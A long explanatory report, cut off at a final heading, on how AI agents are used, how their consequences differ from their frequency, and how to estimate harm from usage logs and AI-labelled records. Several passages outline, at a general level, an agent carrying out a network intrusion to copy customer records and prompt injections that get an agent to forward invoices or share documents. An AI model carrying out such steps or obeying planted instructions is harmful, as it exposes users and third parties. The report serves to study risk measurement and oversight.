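# How people use AI agents in practice, and what agent actions lead to

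## What AI agents do, and why frequency and consequence are different measures

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to act, for example by running code, sending messages, editing files or operating a web browser. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ordinary software carries out the actions the model selects. According to NIST, the US standards agency, agents can now work for hours on their own, write and debug code, manage email and calendars, and shop.

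Researchers who study agents in use mostly measure frequency, by counting agents' actions by type and line of work. Anyone deciding how closely to watch an agent also needs to know about consequence, meaning what an action changes in the world. Frequency can be a poor guide to consequence. One agent may answer a million routine emails and leave nobody worse off, while another copies a company's entire customer database in an afternoon.

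### Two jobs, from instruction to effect

Suppose a shop owner connects an agent to the shop's mailbox and tells it to sort this morning's mail and answer anyone who asks about opening hours. The language model can only produce output, so to read the mail it produces a short structured request that names a tool, such as search_emails, and fills in the details the tool needs, here today's date. The surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, runs the search on the mail server and adds the results to the text the model works from. The model then produces its next request, perhaps to file a message under "suppliers". Each request to use one tool once is a tool call. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this process as a loop of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. About twenty calls later, the agent reaches a customer's question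 about opening hours. The model produces a send_email request with an address and two sentences about Saturday hours, the mail server delivers the message, and the customer decides to come at four o'clock. The customer's decision is the effect in the world, and the agent's software has no record of it.

An agent in a cyber operation runs through the same loop. The attacker might instruct it to break into a company's network and bring back the customer records. Its main tool is a command line, where it can run code. One call lists the company's machines that are reachable from the internet, another checks which of them run outdated software, and another exploits a known flaw. Once inside, the agent searches files for passwords, logs in to a database and copies the records to a computer that the attacker controls. Individually, many of these calls resemble routine work by programmers and security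 staff, but together they give the attacker the personal details of thousands of people who never dealt with the agent. Attackers exploited general-purpose code tools for cyber espionage in 2025, according to *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026).

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives email triage and cyber espionage as examples of how widely agent deployments vary in consequence. Yet each job might involve thirty tool calls, which would make them equal in a simple count.

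### What an agent does, and what it may do

A turn starts when an agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. A session is a connected series of turns. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes it as alternating prompts from the user and actions by the agent. If the shop owner reads the agent's report and asks it to do yesterday's mail as well, a new turn begins in the same session.

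The action space is the set of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow it to take, including those it never takes. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, sorts tools by their direct impact: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which came out of a workshop with about 140 experts, uses the same three categories. An email agent uses a perception tool to search a mailbox and an action tool to send a reply. Tools also differ in generality. A tool that only files messages adds little to the action space, whereas a command line or web browser lets an agent do much of what a person could do at a computer.

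Autonomy is how far an agent works without human direction or approval in a given deployment, and it varies separately from the action space. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Singapore government's guidance for organisations that deploy agents, illustrates this with a software engineering agent. One version can browse the web and change files but needs a person's approval at each step, so it has a large action space and little autonomy. Another has more autonomy but a smaller action space, because it can search and read any file it needs to diagnose a fault but cannot change them.

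Oversight is any arrangement that lets people see, approve, stop or correct what an agent does. A familiar form is the permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse one action before it runs. Auto-approve is a setting that lets actions run without the user approving each one. IMDA describes intermediate arrangements, in which some agents need approval at significant steps, such as any payment, and others need it only at critical ones, such as deleting a database or paying more than a fixed amount. With the least oversight, the agent acts alone, and people may audit its actions afterwards.

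### Why studies settle on tool use

People disagreed about what "agent" meant long before language models. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) quotes a popular 1999 textbook in which Weiss found no universally accepted definition and plenty of controversy. Regulators still have not settled on a definition. The OECD working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* compares current ones, and Darous (2026), in *Agentic AI*, an article for the French data protection authority, counts around ten in that paper. The European Commission's definition covers AI systems that take in information from their surroundings and act on it, which is broad enough to include a robot vacuum cleaner, while the Spanish data protection agency's definition requires a language model.

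Weiss thought people agreed that autonomy was central to agents. But autonomy is hard to measure because much of it depends on what a person did or did not do while the agent ran. Tool calls leave a definite record, so Anthropic defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions. Anthropic explains that when a customer builds an agent on its models, it sees only separate requests. It knows little about the system that sent them and cannot reliably join them into sessions, but it can examine each tool call in its immediate context. Stein studies agents from outside, through the tools that developers publish for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. These tools indicate what agents could do, even where outsiders cannot observe them doing it.

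Defining agents as AI systems that use tools is sensible, but it groups together very different systems. A chatbot that looks up one web page meets the definition, and so does a system that rewrites software overnight without supervision. Counting tool calls measures how much these systems do, but researchers have to do further work to find out how independently each one ran and what its actions led to.

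### What makes a consequence serious

Security researchers test agents by planting hostile instructions in material the agent reads, then recording whether the attack succeeded. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) gives two hypothetical cases that show how counting successes can hide differences in consequence. Each case counts as one success, but in the first the agent saves the attacker's note to a file that only the agent can read, while in the second it shares a sensitive document with an outsider, who keeps access to it.

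Telling such episodes apart takes at least three judgements. Severity is how bad the result is if the action goes wrong. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo it, and how hard that would be. Reach is how many people it affects. Human rights practice has long used a similar split. The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Severe human rights impact* lists scale (how grave the impact is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediability (how hard it is to restore them to where they were). Any one of these can be enough to make an impact severe. The terms differ between fields. In the UN text, "severe" is the overall judgement based on all three, while Owiredu-Ashley uses "scope" for whether an effect stays within the user's own files or affects another party, regardless of how many people are involved.

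An action can be irreversible and still have only minor consequences. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) also puts messages to outsiders in the least recoverable of its five classes, even when the sender can delete the stored copy, because deletion doesn't affect a reader who has already seen the message. But most such emails matter very little. For example, if an agent emails a customer the wrong Saturday opening hours, the customer makes a wasted trip and the shop apologises.

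Changing a leaked password takes a minute and makes the old one useless. But before then, whoever holds it may have read the mailbox, copied the customer list and created a second account for later. The new password doesn't undo any of that. Waghmare and Sufi make a similar point in general terms when they distinguish restoring a state from compensating for a change, since people can suffer serious harm before any compensation arrives.

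Reach, the number of people an action affects, also varies independently of how severe the harm is and how easily it can be corrected. A wrong price is equally mild for each reader and equally easy to correct in one email or on a public web page, but the web page may mislead thousands of people before anyone notices. A wrong dose in one patient's record affects only one person but may be the most harmful of the three errors.

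Agents' actions build on each other, a complication that chatbots mostly lack. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible step limits what can be corrected later, so the harm from a mistake includes everything that follows from it. If the shop's agent misreads a label and deletes the originals at step two, it cannot recover them later, however carefully it works.

### The same call can be trivial or grave

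A tool's name is a poor guide to the consequences of using it, so we can't measure consequence by sorting tools once into harmless and dangerous and counting calls to the dangerous ones. A call to delete_file may remove a scratch file that the agent created a minute earlier. The same call with a different file location, which can be a difference of a few characters, may remove the production database, the live store of records on which a business runs. Stein notes that agents in real use have already deleted live databases by mistake.

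Whether a deletion is reversible depends on more than the file. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

- a full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made beforehand;
- the person or agent responsible already has the authority to put that state back without anyone else's help;
- no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

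A database with nightly backups fails the first condition for everything entered since the last backup. It fails the second if only an administrator can run the restore. Even a successful restore can do damage, because restoring yesterday's copy of a shared file erases whatever a colleague has added since.

Context also includes the agent's other tools. As the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explain, the tool search_emails is neither safe nor dangerous in itself. Language models cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from those an attacker has hidden in an email or a calendar entry. An agent that can only search a mailbox may read a hidden instruction to forward the latest invoices, but it cannot carry it out. If the agent also has a tool for sending messages, it can forward them. Developers can label a tool as read-only or destructive, and some software uses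 the labels to choose when to show a permission prompt. But the protocol treats the labels as hints, and an untrusted supplier can attach a false one. The experts at NIST's workshop ran into the same difficulty when they discussed classifying tools by risk, because a tool's risk depends on the conditions in which someone deploys it.

A record of a call to delete_file shows that the agent deleted a file. Judging the consequence requires knowing where the file was, whether it was backed up, what else the agent had permission to do, and what happened next, often in a system that belongs to someone else. EU law defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to the OECD's guidance on due diligence for AI. A usage count can help estimate the probability if we also know how often such calls go wrong, but it doesn't measure severity.

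### What tests before release leave out

The tests developers run before releasing a model can establish that it is able to break into a practice network, or that it follows instructions planted in an email. They provide much weaker evidence of how people will use the model.

Two people can use the same model with the same mail tools and face different risks. One keeps permission prompts on and reads every draft before it goes out, while the other turns on auto-approve and leaves the agent unattended. A bad email is far more likely to reach a customer in the second case, but a pre-release test of the model gives the same result for both. Anthropic argues that autonomy belongs to a deployment, and that the model, the user and the product together produce it. The model may stop to ask a question or carry on. The user chooses what to delegate and when to step in, and those habits change with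 experience. The product's designers choose the default settings and how easy the agent is to interrupt. Anthropic sells models and agents and holds usage records that outsiders lack, so it has some interest in such records being valued, but its argument does not rest on its data.

Testing the finished product with recruited users helps, but people behave differently when the mailbox is not their own and nothing real depends on the outcome. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* instead scores an agent for impact and oversight from the code that runs it, which avoids the cost and danger of running the agent. The code can show that an approval step exists, but not whether the person at that step reads anything before clicking. IMDA advises organisations to test agents first, then release them gradually and keep monitoring, because nobody can anticipate every risk.

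Evidence about agents in actual use comes in several kinds, which suit different questions:

- **Company logs:** what do agents do, how often, and how closely do people supervise them?
- **Public traces**, such as tool registries, download counts and code repositories: what are people building and adopting beyond the view of any single company?
- **Surveys and interviews:** which tasks do people hand over, which do they keep, and why?
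- **Experiments:** what changes in the behaviour of an agent, or of its supervisor, when a researcher alters one condition?
- **Incident reports:** what harm has followed, and to whom? The OECD's guidance distinguishes an incident, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, from a hazard, which could plausibly lead to one.

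## How usage counts relate to expected harm

Getting from a count of agents' actions to an amount of harm takes two more numbers, which usage data doesn't supply: the chance that an action of that kind goes wrong, and the loss if it does. Multiplying the three for each kind of action and adding up the results gives the expected harm:

*expected harm = the sum, over all kinds of action, of (number of actions × chance that one goes wrong × loss if it does)*

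"Expected" has its statistical meaning here, an average over many repetitions. The idea is much older than AI agents. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) describes risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a possible event, its likelihood and its consequences. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that the Act doesn't specify how to combine probability and severity. The sum above is the most straightforward reading.

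### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. In one month, a company's agents carry out a million email actions and a thousand actions on live production systems. The email actions go wrong 0.1% of the time, and each failure costs an average of $5 in apologies and staff time. The production actions go wrong 1% of the time, and each failure costs an average of $100,000.

| Kind of action | Actions | Chance of error | Loss per error | Expected errors | Expected loss |
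|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | $5 | 1,000 | $5,000 |
| Production systems | 1,000 | 1% | $100,000 | 10 | $1,000,000 |

Email accounts for 99.9% of the actions and about 0.5% of the expected loss. Error counts are only slightly better than action counts as a guide to expected loss, since 99% of the errors are also in emails. The result does not depend on the exact error rates, because production errors would still make up about 95% of the expected loss if they were ten times rarer.

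Growth figures can mislead in the same way. If email use doubles next month, total agent activity will almost double, but the expected loss will rise by only half a percent. If production actions double instead, total activity will barely change, while the expected loss will nearly double. Counts are a decent guide to expected harm when losses per action are similar across kinds of action, but here those losses differ by a factor of 20,000.

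The chance that an action "goes wrong" depends on at least two events. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, separates the chance of a failure from the chance that the failure causes harm once the safeguards have acted. Suppose the agent issues a bad command in 5% of its production actions, and an automatic check stops four out of five of those commands. Bad commands then get through in 1% of production actions, which is the figure in the table. A better check would reduce the expected loss without changing the usage count.

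*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) accounts for reversibility by reducing the damage in proportion to the chance of recovery, which is the chance that someone notices the error in time multiplied by the chance that they can then repair it. If staff notice half of the errors in time and can repair 80% of those, 60% of the damage remains.

People who use the sum also need to define failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the number of queries by a measured failure rate and tries three definitions of failure: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus failures to refuse, and both plus gibberish. A broader definition raises the failure rate but should lower the average loss per failure. Combining the rate from a broad definition with the average loss from a narrow one will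 overstate the harm.

The sum also doesn't subtract the losses that would occur without the agent. Srivastava measures loss against a stated baseline, such as the same work done without the AI system, so the result can be negative. If the company's own engineers got 2% of production actions wrong, with the same loss per error, handing the work to the agent would halve the expected loss.

### What the sum leaves out

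**Correlated failures.** Expected losses can be added even when failures are linked, as Srivastava notes, but the links change how much the total loss varies. If the thousand production actions fail independently, nearly every month will have between 3 and 20 failures. If instead all the agents run on the same model, a faulty update might make every action fail in one month out of a hundred, with no failures in the other 99. The average is still ten failures a month and the expected loss is still $1 million, but the company loses $100 million in a single month, which it may not survive.

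Safeguards can also fail together. If a human reviewer misses 10% of bad actions and an automatic check misses 20%, the share that gets past both is 2% only if the two miss actions for unrelated reasons. If the reviewer tends to miss the same well-disguised errors as the software, up to 10% may get through. Srivastava therefore asks organisations to write down a severe but plausible scenario, without giving it a probability, and check whether they could withstand it.

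A table of error rates would miss deliberate misuse. If an attacker used an agent to steal customer records, the table would list the theft as a completed task. Srivastava calculates misuse separately, by multiplying the chance of an attempt, the chance that it succeeds against the controls, and the severity. The chance of an attempt is hard to estimate because it changes with the system and its defences. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* observes that attackers actively try to make past estimates obsolete, so past rates predict attacks poorly, even though they are a reasonable guide to typing errors. A capable attacker also deletes logs and works faster than the people repairing the damage, so recovery is least likely after the most damaging attacks.

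Adding up losses requires a common unit, usually money, but some losses have no fair price. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission concluded that it could not put a monetary value on effects on fundamental rights. Courts sometimes have to choose a figure anyway. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. Applying that figure to a leak of 10,000 customer records would give €4 million, but it would assign the same €400 loss to someone who gets a few more junk emails and someone hiding from a violent former partner.

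One alternative is to rank harms by severity without putting a monetary value on them. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implies this approach, with regulators judging severity first and probability afterwards. They worry that multiplying the two can class an extreme but very unlikely harm as minimal risk. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) scores an agent's safety from the probability of a violation and its expected severity, but cautions against averaging that score with other measures of reliability. In such an average, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could look reliable.

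### How the unit of counting changes the picture

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one programmer gives an agent a long coding job. The agent makes 1,000 tool calls and processes two million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. On the same day, 100 customers of a payment app each ask its agent to make one payment, which takes one tool call and 1,000 tokens.

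| Unit counted | Coding | Payments | Coding as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2,000,000 | 100,000 | 95% |
| Tool calls | 1,000 | 100 | 91% |
| Deployments | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Sessions | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Users | 1 | 100 | 1% |

An analyst could truthfully report that agents mostly write code or that they mostly make payments, depending on what the analyst counts. Counting tokens is useful for estimating computing costs, and counting deployments is useful to a regulator who wants to know how many systems to inspect. Neither count measures how many people agents affect, and even a count of users leaves out the other people affected by an agent's actions. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample of single tool calls over-represents deployments that make many calls in a row, such as software work with repeated file edits.

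The choice of unit does not change the expected harm as long as the error rate and the loss use the same unit as the count. If each call in the coding job has a 0.01% chance of going wrong, independently of the rest, a job of 1,000 calls has about a 9.5% chance of at least one error. Multiplying the number of jobs by the rate per call, instead of the rate per job, would understate the number of errors about a thousandfold.

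Gasiola and colleagues show how this ambiguity could matter in law. A company can define the event as "this interaction causes harm" or as "some interaction causes harm this year". If each interaction has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm and there are five million independent interactions a year, the second event is more than 99% likely. Gasiola and colleagues warn that companies classifying their own systems may choose whichever definition suits them, which they call "risk hacking".

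Another option is to weight each action by the number of people it reaches. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of views, rather than the share of posts, that go to content that breaks its rules, because one post may get a million views and another none.

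### What a clean sample proves

The worst failures may be so rare that a sample contains none, but that doesn't make their probability zero. If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent cases, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the true rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. The rule works well once *n* is above 30.

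If a sample of one million agent actions contains no failures of a particular kind, the upper bound on the rate of that failure is still three per million. At that rate, a billion actions would produce about 3,000 failures. If each cost $100,000, the total would be $300 million.

The true number might also be zero, so treating the bound as an estimate is a mistake. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using 95% upper bounds in later decisions to be cautious can backfire. If an organisation does this for every imaginable disaster, the ones it has studied least will dominate the total, because smaller samples give higher bounds. It would do better to use what it already knows about each disaster, including evidence from similar systems, and to carry the full range of uncertainty through the calculation.

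A clean test result is more reassuring when the harm would be common in an unsafe system. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of a test in which 520 prompts produce no harmful answers. If the model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, this result is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is strong evidence that the model is the safer one. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the result is only about 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate and hardly helps to tell the two apart.

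The rule of three also requires independent cases, and tool calls are often not independent. Suppose the million clean calls came from 2,000 sessions of 500 calls each, and that failures tend to affect whole sessions, perhaps because the agent misunderstood the task at the start. Then the sample is closer to 2,000 cases than to a million. The upper bound becomes 0.15% of sessions, or 3,000 of the 2 million sessions in a billion calls. If every call in those sessions were bad, there would be 1.5 million bad calls, compared with the upper bound of 3,000 for independent calls.

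Repeated attempts make expected harm even harder to estimate. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study tests that break a dangerous task into stages and start the agent at each stage separately. In their example, the task has four stages and the agent has failed all ten tests at each one. They calculate how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, their mathematical bound gives 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the stages it has passed, as an intruder might keep a stolen password, the number is only 10. Their calculation assumes that the agent does no better at any stage in real use than it did in the tests.

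Medical researchers have long had to interpret reports of "no adverse events." *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they followed for how long. Agent logs are weak on the first point because they rarely show what happened after an action. If a million logged actions include no recorded harm, that may only be because nobody was in a position to record it.

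Researchers can sometimes learn more from a small sample by estimating how close each case came to failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this for requests for dangerous information. The researchers estimated the probability that each request would succeed if someone repeated it many times, rather than noting only whether it succeeded. They then fitted a line through the ten highest results, on a suitable scale, and extended it to predict the worst case in a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, so it doesn't cover attackers who invent something new.

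### When the labels are wrong

Companies have too many records for people to read, and privacy rules may bar people from reading them at all. Companies therefore often use an AI model to label the records, for example by marking each action as reversible or irreversible. When one kind of action is rare, mislabelling even a small share of the other actions can produce more false cases than real ones.

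Two error measures matter. The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other records that it flags by mistake. The share of records flagged is a mixture of both:

*observed rate = true positive rate × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)*

Rearranging this gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

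*true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)*

A model can label more than 99% of agent actions correctly and still be wrong about most of the actions it flags as irreversible. Anthropic's model labelled 0.8% of agent actions irreversible. If it flagged 90% of the irreversible actions and 0.5% of the others (both rates are invented for this example), the true rate would be (0.8 − 0.5) / (90 − 0.5), or about 0.34%. In 100,000 actions, about 335 would be irreversible, and the model would flag 302 of them. It would also wrongly flag 498 of the other 99,665, so more than 60% of the flagged actions would be mistakes.

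If the false positive rate is 0.8%, the corrected rate is zero, and false alarms could account for every flag. If it is 1%, the corrected rate is negative, a sign that at least one of the inputs is wrong. If it is 0.2%, the corrected rate is 0.67%, close to the raw figure. Researchers therefore need to know the false positive rate to within a fraction of a percentage point, and small checks can't provide that precision. If a person reviews 200 ordinary actions and finds that the model wrongly flagged one, the false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to nearly 3%. Finding 50 wrong flags in 10,000 ordinary actions would narrow the range to roughly 0.4% to 0.7%.

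Dobi and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their work at Pinterest. If the true rate and the false positive rate are both 0.1%, about half of all flags are false. They therefore tune their labelling model mainly to avoid false positives, and check any sudden rise in the measured rate before trusting it.

The correction matters much less for common problems. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applied it to security flaws in agent skills, which are add-ons that give agents new abilities. The classifier flagged 26.1% of skills, and the corrected figure was 26.5%, because missed flaws and false alarms almost cancelled out. The correction was this small even though the classifier's false positive rate was 5.8%, about seven times the 0.8% in the example above.

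A labelling model that misses most real cases produces the opposite error, a count that is too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge reviewing agents that handle customers' transactions, and found that it caught only about a fifth of the known patterns of error. In one analysis the judge reported no defects, but without human checks that result put no upper limit on the true rate. Because the one-fifth figure is a detection rate for patterns of error, not for single turns, using it in a formula for turns gives only a rough illustration.

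To correct rates that come from AI judges, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine the Rogan–Gladen correction with a margin of error that includes uncertainty about the judge's own error rates. They also show how to divide human checks between real cases and ordinary records. When real cases are rare, their formula implies that most checks should usually go to ordinary records, because uncertainty about false alarms matters most. In one of their examples, with a fairly inaccurate judge, it took about 200 human labels to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points. That may be good enough for comparing chatbots' test scores, but it is too wide for estimating a rate below 1%.

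Another method, prediction-powered inference, corrects for the judge's errors without estimating its two error rates. Researchers have people check a random sample, measure the average gap between the judge's labels and the human labels, and subtract that gap from the judge's overall rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that this method gives more precise estimates than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. Lee and colleagues reply that it can be biased when the checked records have a different mix of cases from the rest, and that Rogan–Gladen still works then if the judge's error rates stay the same.

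An AI judge's error rates can differ between the models it assesses. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one AI judge mark two models' answers to biology questions. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by the difference between the judge's true and false positive rates, which was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Using one model's error rates for both can make a comparison favour the wrong model, and in some of Fiedler's simulations the corrected comparison was worse than the raw one. A company that measured its labelling errors on last year's agents could create a false trend by applying the same correction to this year's.

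### Choosing which records to check

Human checks are expensive, so it makes sense to concentrate them where serious cases are likely. Researchers can do this with stratified sampling, in which they divide the records into groups, check a chosen number from each, and weight the results by group size.

Suppose that 10,000 out of a million agent actions are payments or deletions, and reviewers can check 2,000 actions. A simple random sample would include only about 20 payments and deletions. If the reviewers instead check 1,000 of them and 1,000 other actions, and find 100 harmful actions in the first group and none in the second, they can estimate that about 1,000 of the 10,000 payments and deletions are harmful. If they didn't weight the results by the size of each group, they would wrongly conclude that 5% of all actions were harmful.

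Dobi and colleagues use a more continuous version. Their system is more likely to select a post if it has many views or a high score from a model that predicts rule-breaking, and then weights each selected post to cancel out this advantage. The system uses the score only to select posts, not to label them. Every post has some chance of being selected, so the system can still find violations that the scoring model missed.

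Finding harmful actions among ordinary ones can take many checks. If the reviewers in the example find nothing harmful in their sample of 1,000 ordinary actions, the rate of harm could still be as high as 0.3%, by the rule of three. At that rate, nearly 3,000 of the 990,000 ordinary actions would be harmful, three times as many as the reviewers estimated among the payments and deletions.

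## Company records of single agent actions

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how risky AI agents' actions are, how independently the agents act and how closely people supervise them. It draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, the channel through which other companies' software sends requests to its models, so the sample covers agents built by thousands of customers. The study also follows whole sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent.

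Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the customers' records, so the company had Claude label them. Claude scored each call for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. It also estimated the line of work, the complexity of the goal, whether the agent had any safeguards, whether a person was involved, and whether anyone could undo the action. The main results were:

- nearly 50% of the calls were in software engineering;
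- 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval;
- 73% appeared to involve a person in some way;
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

Anthropic calls these headline numbers reassuring, but warns that averages can hide the deployments with the most risk and autonomy. That warning deserves at least as much attention as the numbers, because several steps in the analysis make rare uses harder to see.

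### From a tool call to a published figure

Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) introduced a tool for studying usage without reading individual records. Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026. The company first used it on chat conversations, while the February study treats each tool call as a separate record.

When the shop's email agent sends a customer the Saturday opening hours, the record consists of the send_email call and its context (the developer's standing instructions to the agent and the conversation so far). Claude reads the record and answers a fixed set of questions, which Anthropic calls facets. Some facets have multiple-choice or numeric answers, such as a risk score, and software tallies these. Others are open-ended, such as what the agent is doing. Claude might answer "replying to a customer about opening hours", leaving out the names of the shop and the customer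 because it has instructions to omit private details.

The software then groups similar answers. It converts each one into a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, and sorts the lists with a standard method called K-means. K-means starts with a chosen number of groups, puts each answer in the group whose average list is closest to its own, recalculates the averages, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The shop's reply might end up among thousands of other replies to customers. Claude writes a title and a short description for each group, or cluster, and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy from broad to narrow.

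Before researchers see the results, the software removes any cluster with too few records or too few users, and Claude checks the descriptions for identifying details. In the February study, these minimums applied to distinct tool calls and customers. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says that the software merges some clusters that are too small to publish separately. A published cluster can therefore combine quite different activities.

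The guide recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and clusters for exploring what each category contains. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and small variations in Claude's wording can split one topic across several of them. By this standard, the 0.8% figure for irreversible actions is better evidence than the size of any cluster, although it still depends on Claude's labels being right.

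When Anthropic checked the tool's labels by hand in 2024, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster's description. Anthropic cautions against citing that figure for judgements about a model's behaviour, because the check covered only the topics of conversations. For the same reason, the figure provides little support for the risk scores. A comparison more relevant to harm found a correlation of 0.71 between the tool's ratings of how concerning each cluster was and the ratings from Anthropic's existing misuse classifiers, so one set of ratings accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Some of the disagreements arose because the newer tool caught harmful translation requests that the classifiers had missed. Anthropic built both systems, so they could share mistakes.

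Cluster titles tend to exaggerate harm. The published instructions tell Claude to slightly prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude already tends to name even minor problems. If the February study used similar instructions, its most alarming titles may fit the worst records in a cluster better than the typical ones.

According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), a badly worded question can put records into misleading categories, and the mistake is hard to catch because nobody can read the records. Anthropic discarded all the answers to one question in a later study because it suspected this had happened. The February study avoided a common version of the problem by letting Claude answer "not inferable" or "other" when a record contained too little information. Anthropic also checked the labels against internal data where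 it could.

### What kinds of work agents do

Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a blog post from a software company, gives the largest shares of calls as 49.7% for software engineering, 9.1% for back-office automation, 4.4% for marketing, 4.3% for sales, 4.0% for finance and 3.5% for data analysis. No other field comes close to software, but everything else together accounts for just over half of the calls, and finance's 4.0% is about 40,000 calls. The title of The Decoder's news article about the study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, is therefore stronger than the figures support.

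These are shares of tool calls, so long coding jobs count for more because they make many calls, and software probably accounts for a smaller share of tasks. The sample also comes from a single company's customers, and developers may choose Claude for coding more often than for other work. The study is good evidence of where Claude's tool calls came from in that period, but much weaker evidence of how many agents exist in each industry.

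### How often a person is involved

A person can be "involved" in a tool call without supervising it. Anthropic notes that many records contain human writing even when nobody is directing the agent, for example when the agent moderates a message that someone posted online. When staff checked Claude's labels, the "no person involved" labels were nearly always correct, but Claude sometimes labeled a person as involved when nobody was. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

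By that reasoning, at least 27% of the calls, or about 270,000 in the sample, had nobody involved as far as the record shows. If Claude was wrong about just 5% of the calls it labelled as involving a person, another 36,000 would belong in that group. However, some customers have staff who review an agent's work later, in software that Anthropic can't see, so the share of actions that a person eventually checks could be higher than 73%, which is an upper bound only on the involvement visible in the record.

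Anthropic also describes the 80% figure for safeguards as an upper bound on direct human oversight. The bound is loose because the 80% includes agents whose only safeguard is restricted permissions, which can be very useful but don't mean that a person is watching the agent.

Outside evidence gives another reason not to treat involvement as approval. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined the code of 41 open-source hosts, the programs that connect a model to MCP tools. By default, 32 had no step at which a person approves an action, though operators can add one. The 32 included all 16 software development kits in the sample, which programmers use to build their own agents. This is compatible with the 73%, since a person can instruct an agent through a host that has no approval step, but it suggests that some of the people Anthropic counted took part in the conversation without a chance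 to refuse an action.

Human involvement was less common in harder tasks. Claude found it in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on highly complex ones.

Anthropic's two explanations are that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more independence. The second explanation relies on Claude Code data because API records don't include how long someone has been using agents. Labeling errors may also account for part of the gap. Simple jobs such as moderating comments involve a lot of human writing, so if Claude mistook that writing for human involvement more often in those jobs, the 87% would be too high.

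If the gap is real, its importance depends on what the complex tasks are. Anthropic's examples include writing a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, which is difficult but rarely dangerous. They also include autonomously searching for zero-day exploits, which attack software through flaws its makers don't yet know about. Because the percentage for complex tasks combines both kinds, it doesn't show whether people watch agents more closely when the task is dangerous.

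### How many actions are irreversible

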